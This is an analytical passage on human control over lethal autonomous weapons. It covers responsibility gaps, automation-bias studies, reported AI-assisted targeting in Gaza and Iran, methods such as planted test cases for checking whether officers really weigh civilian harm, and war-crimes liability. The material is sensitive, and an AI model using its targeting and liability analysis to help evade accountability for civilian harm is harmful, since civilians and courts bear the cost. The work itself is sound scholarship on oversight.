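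In *Programmed to Obey*, the lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) find it unclear how the decision to program and deploy a weapon against a lawful target differs morally from a soldier's decision to fire at the same target. Compassion might be the difference, but soldiers also bring anger and cruelty to the battlefield.

Shany and Shereshevsky therefore base their argument on choice. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War, in which he did not shoot an enemy soldier he had in view, partly because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. A human attacker is always free to hold fire, with or without a good reason, and the person under attack can hope for that. An autonomous weapon removes this possibility because it fires at whatever matches its target profile.

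This argument supports only meaningful control. Shany and Shereshevsky assume that the weapons obey the law at least as well as soldiers do, and they set aside responsibility for violations. They concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might justify the loss of choice, and that one able to imitate human restraint would weaken their case, although they see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon.

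The officer who launches the munition in use B can also choose not to launch it. Shany and Shereshevsky do not count this as control, which they define as the ability to intervene while a weapon is engaging its target. Their definition is open to dispute, but an officer who decides at noon to attack any radar in an area does give up the ability to respond at three o'clock to the sight of a particular crew. The argument is much weaker for the ship's gun in use A, which destroys missiles and normally kills nobody.

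In the ICRC blog post *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz (2018) warns that a consensus on human control may resolve some questions of legal accountability but leave the ethical ones open. She gives three reasons why people may be unable to act as moral agents when they use such weapons. First, they tend to accept a computer's answer without deliberating. Second, they often cannot examine the data and logic behind it, and the data leave out whatever is hard to put into numbers, such as friendship or enmity. Third, the weapons are attractive largely because they act faster than people can.

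Schwarz relies on general research into how people use computers and does not measure any weapon, and she allows that training and experience might overcome the habit of quick acceptance. Training would not help much with speed, because nobody can learn to deliberate in a fraction of a second. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes the same separation on the road, among people who can no longer steer an intelligent system effectively but are still technically in the loop or legally liable for it. A treaty that only required states to name a responsible commander would permit this for weapons too.

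### Four combinations, and where the three uses belong

If each kind of control can be present or absent, there are four cases. "Answerable" here refers to individuals, since a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces in any event.

| Case | Does a person decide the moral question? | Is someone answerable? | Illustration | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | An officer weighs the strike on the radar beside the house and signs the order | A, while the surroundings match what the captain considered; B at launch |
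| Moral judgement only | Yes | No | A panel weighs the strike with care but votes in secret, and no rule makes anyone answer for the result | None of the three |
| Liability only | No | Yes | An operator approves a strike without looking at it, and the log records the operator's name | C, with a long list and little time; B after a foreseeable change |
| Neither | No | No | A weapon hits a school, and nobody chose the strike, could have foreseen it or could have stopped it | B after a change that nobody could have foreseen |

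**Use A has both kinds of control, provided that someone considered the surroundings.** Before switching the gun to automatic, the captain can check for friendly aircraft and fishing boats and decide that the gun may fire at anything that approaches like a missile. This one decision can reasonably cover every later shot because the shots are so similar. If the ship then sails into a busy air corridor with the gun still on automatic, the captain is still answerable but has not decided whether the new risk is acceptable, so the use moves to "liability only".

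Use B changes category during the flight. At launch, the officer has considered the area and can answer for the decision. If civilians later gather around the radar, the officer has not considered whether to strike with them there. An officer who knew that the area had a market every afternoon should have expected them and may be liable. If they came because of an earthquake, perhaps nobody is liable. A shorter flight would make both cases less likely, and a reliable video link and an abort command would let someone make a new decision.

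Use C is the hardest to place. Liability is easy to assign, because a named officer has approved each target. Shany and Shereshevsky would also find the choice they care about, because the officer can still formally reject any name, even under strong pressure to accept the software's recommendation. They point out that the law treats soldiers in combat as responsible even though they also act under heavy pressure. But an officer who has ten seconds for each name and sees only a score has no opportunity to consider whether a person should die, so the formal ability to refuse does not amount to deciding. Use C therefore belongs under "liability only" when the officer works in this way. If the officer had enough time and information, it could move to "both" without any change to the software that produces the list.

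### The responsibility gap

According to Veluwenkamp, Sparrow argued in 2007 that under humanitarian law it must always be possible to justly hold someone responsible for deaths in war. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is impermissible if they cause deaths for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Several philosophers deny that such gaps in responsibility exist.

Burri, among others, thinks careful commanders can avoid the problem. A conscientious commander deploys a weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. If she deploys it anywhere else, she is responsible for what follows.

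For this to work, the commander must be able to predict what the weapon will do. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has defined the control she needs. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

- If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

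The outcome in use B can be defined as "the radar is destroyed and no civilian dies". Launching the munition over an empty plain may well meet both conditions. In a town where the radar can be parked beside a clinic, the launch fails the first condition, even if the munition works as its makers intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that a commander in a crowded or fast-changing setting may plausibly say she could not have known. The engineers, programmers and people who reviewed the weapon can point to their limited parts in the decision. Each excuse may be reasonable, but if a court accepts all of them, it has nobody to convict.

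Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that can arise even when the programmers know the weapon's limits. The programmers assume that the commanders are responsible for how the weapon is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. As a result, nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

### Whether liability can be fair without a decision

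If it is unfair to hold people liable for decisions they did not make, effective control seems to require meaningful control, and the distinction between them disappears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give this objection some support, arguing that blaming a person who lacked the relevant control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court, however much governments want somebody to be responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) notes that some legal frameworks treat control as a threshold for liability. Davidovic adds that a responsible person needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about what an algorithm will do, because on some accounts ignorance would otherwise excuse them.

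But two familiar forms of liability do not require the person to have decided on the harmful act. Davidovic notes that under strict liability, the law can treat a system's owner as in control of it and responsible for its malfunctions. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if the superiors knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

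Command responsibility still depends on a personal failure, such as neglecting to supervise, so the objection is partly right that people should be punished only if they did something wrong. But that wrong can be a separate decision from the one about whom to kill, made by another person at another time. For example, a colonel who skipped a training course may be liable for a strike that a lieutenant approved, but the colonel's liability would not show that the lieutenant had considered the victims.

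Strict liability is a weaker answer when the harm amounts to a war crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that states could make up for a loss of criminal responsibility by paying for all the damage their weapons do. In their view, compensation, which repairs some of the harm, and conviction, which condemns the wrongdoer, cannot replace each other. The two kinds of control are therefore easiest to separate when the only legal question is who must pay compensation. They overlap most when someone is tried for choosing an unlawful target, because much of the evidence of intent would also be evidence of the moral decision.

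### Responsibility that several people share

Miller challenges a different assumption, that either job belongs to a single person. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew watches the man on video, analysts conclude that he is burying one, the commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action. Each person intentionally does one part, believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each is morally responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing.

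Miller also uses this argument to answer the responsibility gap. He holds that leaders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the resulting harm, and that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He accepts that a legal gap may remain, and thinks institutions can close it by redesigning military roles to include specific duties and penalties. He would allow courts to hold a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates.

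Miller therefore separates moral responsibility from liability. In the drone example everyone involved is morally responsible for the death, but he says the commander alone might answer for it institutionally, depending on the rules in force. His account also makes it harder to identify who decided the moral question. The analysts may have considered only whether the man was laying a bomb, the operator may have relied on the commander, and the commander may have taken the analysts' conclusion as settling the matter. They could share responsibility for the death even though none of them had asked whether the strike was worth the risk to a family in the next field.

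The two accounts reach different conclusions about the programmers and commanders whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Miller could hold both groups jointly responsible, since the programmers knew the weapon's limits and the commanders should have known them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still find a gap in responsibility, because they require one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its effects. Their stricter condition is better for preventing harm, because a commander who knows the weapon's limits can keep it away from a town. Sharing out the blame after an attack does not give the commander that knowledge beforehand.

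## Measuring whether a person made the moral decision

An assessor cannot observe whether anyone weighed the harm a strike would do to civilians, so has to rely on proxies. The main candidates are the time people take to decide, the information they see, their power to refuse, how often they refuse, and whether their decisions change when morally relevant facts change.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

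Use C, in which an officer approves targets from a software-generated list, resembles a practice that journalists have reported. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected fighters. An intelligence officer told the magazine that reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

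The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also call the reports that decisions were made within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

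The time per target therefore remains in dispute. But if this second account is right, someone made an important moral decision earlier, by choosing the confidence level. A commander who accepts a list of 1,000 people, each 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, should expect about 100 of them not to be fighters. An assessor would want to know who chose that level, and whether they considered how many people would die by mistake.

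Less is known about Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg reporting from March 2026, write that the American command in the region made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the war that year. The software combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Senior commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. This is evidence of speed and scale, but it doesn't show how long anyone considered a target or how many targets commanders rejected.

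Staff numbers are also not enough to tell whether a person made the moral decision. Before 2026, an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. Each target may now get a hundredth of the human attention, but most of the 2,000 may have spent their time collating data, which requires no moral judgement.

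### Time to decide

Targeting software can record when an officer opens a target's file and when they approve or reject the target. A very short interval is good evidence that this officer did not weigh the strike, because nobody can read an estimate of civilian harm and compare it with the value of the target in two seconds. Other people may have weighed it earlier, so the record should cover everyone who reviewed the target. If Israeli analysts did examine each name independently, the 20 seconds would cover only the last step of the review.

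A long interval is much weaker evidence, because an officer who opens ten files at once and approves them all five minutes later will leave ten records of five minutes each. A compulsory delay would also produce long intervals without making anyone think about the decision.

Having more time does little to help people who lack the information to check a recommendation. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone warfare. They first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had as long as they needed to decide which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered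 again and chose whether to fire a missile.

| Result | Experiment 1: 135 people, in a laboratory | Experiment 2: 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

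Participants rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and the less confident they were, the more likely they were to change their answers when the robot disagreed. People who thought the robot was intelligent also followed it more. Its appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65.1 per cent of those with a machine that gave its view in a text box. Participants still showed some reluctance to kill, since they were less likely to change their minds after initially identifying civilians than after initially identifying enemies.

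The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to model real military procedures. They tested memory for a fact and did not ask whether killing the people in the image would be justified. But an officer who sees only a name and a score is in a similar position to the participants, because both lack the evidence needed to challenge the software and would not get it by taking another minute.

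### Information shown

The software can save a copy of each screen and log which documents the officer opened, so that reviewers can check what the officer could have considered. If nothing on the screen described the likely civilian harm, and nobody gave the officer an estimate by other means, the officer cannot have weighed it.

People ignore much of what is on a screen, so displaying information to them does not show that they used it. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to allocate scarce hospital beds in a simulated pandemic, with a software partner that explained its advice or decisions. The professionals made little use of the explanations during the task, although they said afterwards that they found them useful. The researchers suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the software may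 explain this. A study of seven people cannot establish how common this behaviour is, but it shows why a requirement to display information is not enough.

An assessor could also hide the file after some decisions and ask the officer how many civilians were likely to be nearby. Officers who cannot answer did not take those civilians into account. A correct answer shows that the officer paid attention, though the officer may still have approved the strike out of habit.

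### Power to refuse

An officer who cannot stop a strike is not deciding on it. Assessors can check whether written orders give the officer this power, then test it in an exercise by having an officer reject a target and seeing whether the attack stops. They should also compare the effort required to approve and to reject a target. If approval takes one click but rejection takes a written justification and a call to a superior, the officer has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the target.

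An organisation can have orders and buttons for human control in place and still expect people not to use them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. Established practice favoured the automated settings, which made those accidents more likely. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can also instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If an assessor found that officers under such a procedure never refused to follow the algorithm, this would be better evidence of what their superiors expected than of how the officers made decisions.

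### Rate of refusals

The refusal rate is the share of reviewed targets that an officer rejects. It is simple to record, and an officer who has approved thousands of targets without a refusal should arouse suspicion. But the software may have produced an excellent list, so even a rate of zero is not enough to show that the officer approved targets without judging them.

An officer can also reach a higher refusal rate without reading the files. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 names on a list are mistakes. One officer reads every file and rejects 100 names, 80 of them mistakes. Another rejects every tenth name without reading anything and catches about 10 mistakes. Both have a refusal rate of 10 per cent, so both would meet a required minimum of 10 per cent.

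Rejecting the software's output can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the ship's crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Experiments on wrong advice

Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers know when the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They believed the advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst.

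People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI therefore seems to make people more compliant than little or none. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so listening to an adviser was often sensible.

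In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against visible features of the aircraft, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

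The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the comparison group. The estimate allows for that, and a clear difference remains. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups failed to follow in about 45 per cent of the easier AI rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because some of those people may have been confident in their first answer.

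The new result makes it risky to apply figures from the general public to trained officers, though it does not overturn the earlier findings. The reason for the difference is uncertain, because West Point both selects its cadets and teaches them about AI, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were volunteers who received bonus marks for taking part, and they answered at a desk with no lives at stake.

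The cadets' results also look much better than those of Holbrook and colleagues, partly because the two teams counted differently. Holbrook's percentages cover only disagreements with the robot, while the cadets' figure covers every easier round with wrong AI advice. The other difference is that the cadets could still see the evidence. For use C, this is a reason to give officers the underlying material as well as the software's conclusion.

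### Why accuracy is the wrong measure in a dilemma

Researchers can mark an aircraft identification as right or wrong, but they cannot do this for an officer's decision about whether to strike a radar beside a house that is probably empty though it may be sheltering twenty people. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) examines cases in which the reasons neither make one option better than the other nor make the two equally good.

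This is different from a tie. If two options are equal, tossing a coin is a rational way to choose, and any small improvement to one of them should decide the choice. Suppose an officer finds the case for striking the radar and the case for holding fire evenly balanced. New intelligence then lowers the chance that twenty people are in the house from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. If the options had been equal, the officer would now clearly have to strike. Most people would still find the choice hard, which suggests that the options were never equal.

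More data or computing power would not remove this kind of difficulty. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages. The officer can negotiate or punish, and has to consider justice, deterrence and reconciliation. A programmer could give each of these a numerical weight and calculate an answer, but the weights would be made up, as would any weights given to deaths and military advantage.

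An assessor who scored moral decisions for accuracy would have to choose one option as the correct answer. Two officers could then consider the same strike with equal care, decide differently, and get opposite scores. An officer who copied the software's answer without reading anything would get the same score as the software. Accuracy is still the right measure for factual questions, such as whether a vehicle is a radar.

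Dilemmas also make it easier to defer to software. Kozlovski warns that when several options are reasonable, people may see no reason to challenge the one a system recommends, and gradually stop making decisions of their own. Explaining the recommendation may not help. In his example, a meal planner recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. That is a reason to choose the banana, but the pear is sweet, and the explanation cannot show why creaminess should count for more. Similarly, a targeting screen that lists only the evidence against a man gives the officer nothing to weigh against it.

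Some theorists would have software make no recommendation in moral dilemmas, though this would make it much less useful if dilemmas are common. A simpler precaution is for an officer to record a decision and the main reasons on each side before seeing the recommendation, just as people in the experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The assessor would then know what the officer decided independently and how often the recommendation changed that decision.

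### Comparing decisions with a person's own values

When there is no correct answer to compare a decision with, an assessor can compare it with the values of the person who made it. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried this with 21 people who had no medical training, using a version of the pandemic simulation. Participants first stated whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect a patient's priority, and in which direction. Each then assigned several groups of 16 patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or treatment at home.

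The researchers scored each decision +1 if it fitted these values, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 if it was unrelated. For a participant who gave priority to married people, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, sending them to the ward scored 0 and sending them home scored −1. A participant with ten decisions that fitted, two that conflicted and four that were unrelated would average (10 − 2) / 16 = 0.5. The researchers also counted the decisions that a medical expert judged to comply with the guidelines, and asked participants how much control they felt they had.

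Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and followed the guidelines more closely when the software advised them or handled only some of the patients than when it handled all of them. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a similar result from a firefighting simulation with 72 people, in which meaningful human control was higher when the software was less autonomous.

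The score does not show that the person made the decisions. When the software handled patients itself, it followed a model of the participant's own stated values, so it could have scored highly even if the participant paid no attention. Van den Bosch and colleagues see a related problem with their guideline measure. A system may comply with norms by coincidence, so they treat compliance as only weak evidence of control. In targeting, commanders could state in advance how many civilian deaths they would accept for each type of target, but decisions that matched those limits would show only that somebody had set a policy.

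Asking people whether they felt in control is no more reliable. In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) reviews evidence that people can feel strongly in control of a system that does what they intend, even when they contribute nothing directly. People who did decide can also come to feel less in control. The health professionals observed by van der Waa and colleagues felt less control and responsibility when the consequences came much later. The officer in use B, whose munition may strike hours after launch, could react the same way.

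### Decisions that depend on the facts

An officer who refuses a strike near a school may have done so because of the children or for some other reason. To tell which, the assessor needs to know what the officer would have done if the school had been empty. The tracking condition for weapons likewise depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different.

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) applies a similar idea to knowledge. She takes it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if their belief would change when the fact changed. In her example, a tank commander is about to fire at a building when a data feed warns that civilians are in front of it. Civilians are there, but an enemy has taken over the feed and made up the warning. The commander's belief is reasonable because the feed has always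 been reliable, but it is true only by luck, since the warning would have appeared even if no civilians had been there.

If an officer would approve a strike whether or not a family was in the building, the family's presence did not affect the decision. An assessor can test for this by creating cases that differ in one respect and comparing the officer's answers, since nobody can rerun a real strike with different facts.

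### A test with 100 planted cases

Suppose an assessor takes 100 real target files that officers have already approved and alters each one. In 50 of them, the change adds civilians, such as a family moving into the house next door. The other 50 get a change of similar length with no moral significance, such as a new file number and a new description of the road surface. The assessor mixes the files into the normal workload, at the normal pace, and makes sure that nobody can carry out the strikes.

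The software must recommend all 100 strikes. If it withdrew its recommendation whenever civilians were present, officers who always followed it would seem to be responding to the civilians.

| Result | Refused, irrelevant change | Refused, new civilians | Difference | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First force | 5 of 50 (10%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 points | −10 to +14 points |
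| Second force | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 60 points | +45 to +75 points |

In the first force, adding civilians rarely changed a decision. The one extra refusal could easily be chance, and even the top of the interval is only 14 points. The assessor cannot tell from these results why the civilians made so little difference. The screen may have hidden them on a second page, the officers may have overlooked them, or the officers may have noticed them and thought the strikes justified. Asking the officers what they remember would help to separate these explanations. Officers who recall the civilians and can explain why the target was worth those deaths did make a moral decision, possibly a terrible one, but if they cannot recall any civilians, nobody decided that the deaths were acceptable.

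In the second force, the presence of civilians clearly affected decisions. Some of the 15 strikes approved in that half may have been lawful and justified even with civilians nearby, so a pass mark of 100 per cent would be wrong unless every planted case involved harm that no reasonable officer could accept.

But the 70 per cent could come from officers who have learned to reject any file that mentions civilians, and who sometimes miss the mention. To distinguish this habit from weighing civilian harm against the target's value, the assessor can vary both that value and the number of civilians. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

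| Planted case | Refusals by officers who follow a rule | Refusals by officers who weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Two civilians beside a fuel truck | 70% | 80% |
| Two civilians beside an air-defence radar | 70% | 40% |
| Twenty civilians beside the same radar | 70% | 90% |

If the three cases are equally common, both groups refuse 70 per cent of strikes overall, so the simpler test cannot distinguish them. Only the second group responds to how much harm the strike would do and what it would achieve. The changes in harm or benefit between cases have to be large, because in a true dilemma a careful officer may reasonably give the same answer after a small change.

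Even this pattern could come from a more elaborate rule that officers apply without thinking. A force could also train its officers on typical test cases or let only its best officers take part. Assessors can make both harder by choosing the officers at random and writing new cases each time.

The planted cases should also be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Officers who met a planted family every few minutes would become more alert than usual. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each file would see 1,800 files in ten hours, and 100 planted ones would make up about 6 per cent of them.

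Airports use a version of this method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags to check that screeners notice them. The method is more dangerous in war. A screener who mistakes a real weapon for a test image can still stop the bag, but an officer who mistakes a real file for a planted one may approve a strike that kills a family. Assessors could avoid this danger by running the test only in exercises, but officers may be more careful than usual there because they know someone is watching.

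The same test suits the other two uses if the assessor applies it to the decisions people make in them. Captains in use A could decide whether to switch the gun to automatic in 100 simulated situations, half of them with a civilian air corridor nearby. Officers in use B could review 100 launch plans, half of them with a new clinic in the search area. The assessor could not apply the test to the third hour of the munition's flight, because nobody is making decisions by then.

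## Measuring whether a person can be held liable

If the munition in use B hits a minibus in its third hour, much of the evidence about who is liable will be in orders, test reports and software settings that existed before launch. An assessor can therefore check in advance whether anyone would be liable.

International law provides three main routes to liability. A court can convict the individual who committed a war crime, or a commander who failed to prevent or punish one. Other states can hold the attacking state responsible and claim reparation. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) points out that the two criminal routes require stronger proof because a conviction carries more stigma than an order to pay damages and can put someone in prison.

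### Individual crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains two war crimes that fit most unlawful strikes. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Under Article 30, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge:

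- The person meant to act as they did, for example to launch the munition.
- The person meant to cause the result, or was aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events".
- The person knew the relevant facts, for example that the people in a vehicle were civilians.

In use B, the target profile is good evidence of what the officer meant to attack, so an officer who loaded a profile of minibuses would have to explain why. If the officer loaded a radar profile with no reason to doubt it and the munition hit a minibus, the officer made a mistake but committed neither crime.

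A person who relies on a machine's information can still be held liable. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot depends entirely on sensors and computers, but they still regard the pilot as in control. They argue that people remain legally accountable for an attack if they consciously decide to make it and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether it is lawful. An assessor should therefore look for proof that the officer received the munition's error rates for the kind of terrain below it.

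The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the Rome Statute, so their personnel would usually be tried under national law, which may define the required state of mind differently.

### Whether recklessness is enough

A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without justification, while a negligent person may not notice the risk but should have. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) notes that Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes negligence unless another part of the Statute provides for it. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 30 also excludes recklessness, and many cases involving LAWS would depend on the answer.

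Suppose tests show that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle by mistake on one in ten flights over towns. The officer has read the report and launches anyway. The officer does not want to hit civilians and probably will not on any single flight.

On the ICC's reading, this officer lacks the required knowledge. In 2014 its appeals judges held, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, that the person must foresee the result as virtually certain. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute considered a draft definition of recklessness and dropped it. The Statute's definition of the crime of attacking civilians also includes the word "intentionally".

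The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, covers reckless attacks on civilians. Supporters of this view add that Article 30 begins with "unless otherwise provided", which they read as allowing lower standards from elsewhere in the law.

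Armed forces worry about the broader standard because every attack carries some known risk of error. But recklessness covers only unjustified risks, and a one-in-ten chance of hitting a civilian vehicle might be justified when attacking a radar that threatens a whole squadron but not one that threatens nobody. The narrower standard has a worse side effect for LAWS. It gives commanders a reason not to read test reports, because someone who never learns the error rate can't be aware of what it implies.

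The risk also looks different further up the hierarchy. If the flights are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in 50 flights is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

The officer who launches one munition takes a 10 per cent risk of attacking civilians, while the general who approves 50 flights can be almost sure that at least one will do so. The general might still not be *intentionally* attacking civilians, since the general wants every munition to hit a radar, but could hardly claim not to have foreseen the result.

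A new instrument could narrow the dispute over recklessness for its parties by requiring them to make reckless use of LAWS a crime. The CCW's amended protocol on mines already requires penal sanctions for people who violate it and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians, though it is also disputed whether "wilfully" includes recklessness.

### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies command responsibility to military commanders who have "effective command and control" of the forces involved. Prosecutors must prove that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures against them. They must also prove that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. "Should have known" is a form of negligence, so command responsibility is one of the exceptions to Article 30.

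Effective control here means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal developed this test in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp where guards murdered and tortured detainees. Rank alone does not satisfy it. An assessor would need to know whether the commander could actually ground the munitions, change the target profile, remove an officer from duty or open an investigation, and whether incident reports reached the commander.

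A commander's distance from the troops can weaken the case for holding the commander liable. The ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do about troops in another country.

The test depends on the subordinates being people. A munition has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime, and nobody can punish it. If the officer in use B made an honest mistake, no subordinate has committed a crime for the colonel to answer for, even if the colonel should have known that the profile was defective. A weapon failure can therefore rule out the second route to liability as well as the first. In use C, Article 28 applies in the ordinary way if an officer knowingly approves civilians from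 the list as targets and the colonel ignores the reports.

### State responsibility

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they disobey orders. A claimant generally has to prove only that the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations, not that anyone had a guilty mind. For the officer in use B, a personnel record would usually be enough to prove attribution.

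The breach is harder to show because lawyers disagree on whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target violates the rule of distinction. A claimant may do better to rely on the rule of precautions, for example by proving that the state had a test report about minibuses and still sent the munition over a town.

Effective control matters when the fighters do not belong to the state's own forces. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered violations by the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. The court held that this support was not enough to make the violations American acts, which would have required the United States to have effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted a looser test in 1999, under which overall control of an organised armed group is enough, but the ICJ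 kept its own test in 2007.

Neither court had to consider a supplier whose software picks the targets. Suppose a state gives loitering munitions to a militia. If the state's technicians load a new target profile before every mission, that is evidence of control over the operations. If they wrote the profile years ago and the militia chooses where to fly, the state has influenced every strike but may not have controlled any operation in the ICJ's sense.

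### A checklist to complete before launch

The three routes have different conditions, but much of the evidence is the same.

| Question | Evidence to collect | Individual crime | Command responsibility | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the target description? | The approved version of the profile, with names | What the person meant to attack | Which superior could have changed it | Whether state personnel directed the operation |
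| Who knew the error rates? | Test results for similar terrain, with signed receipts | Knowledge of the likely result | What the commander knew or should have known | Whether the precautions were adequate |
| Who could stop the attack? | Written authority and timed trials of the abort command | Whether someone let the attack continue knowingly | Material ability to prevent | Whether cancelling was feasible |
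| Who could investigate and punish? | Disciplinary powers and reporting lines | Little direct use | Material ability to punish | Whether the state met its duty to investigate |
| What will the system log? | A sample log from an exercise | Proof of all the above | Proof of what reached the commander | Proof of who acted and what went wrong |

The assessor should complete the checklist separately for each foreseeable failure, because the people named can differ. If the munition in use B mistakes a minibus for a radar, the assessor should examine who tested the profile and who approved it for use over towns. If it correctly finds a radar but civilians have gathered around it, the assessor should ask who knew about the market and who could still send an abort command. A blank in the second or third row is a warning of a responsibility gap. If every row has a name, an investigator of that failure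 would know whom to question and about what, but this does not establish that anyone is guilty.

### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, a document that would fill in several of these rows ahead of time. It adapts the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would authorise a weapon's future actions in writing, with expert advice and without time pressure, and investigators could examine the document after an incident.

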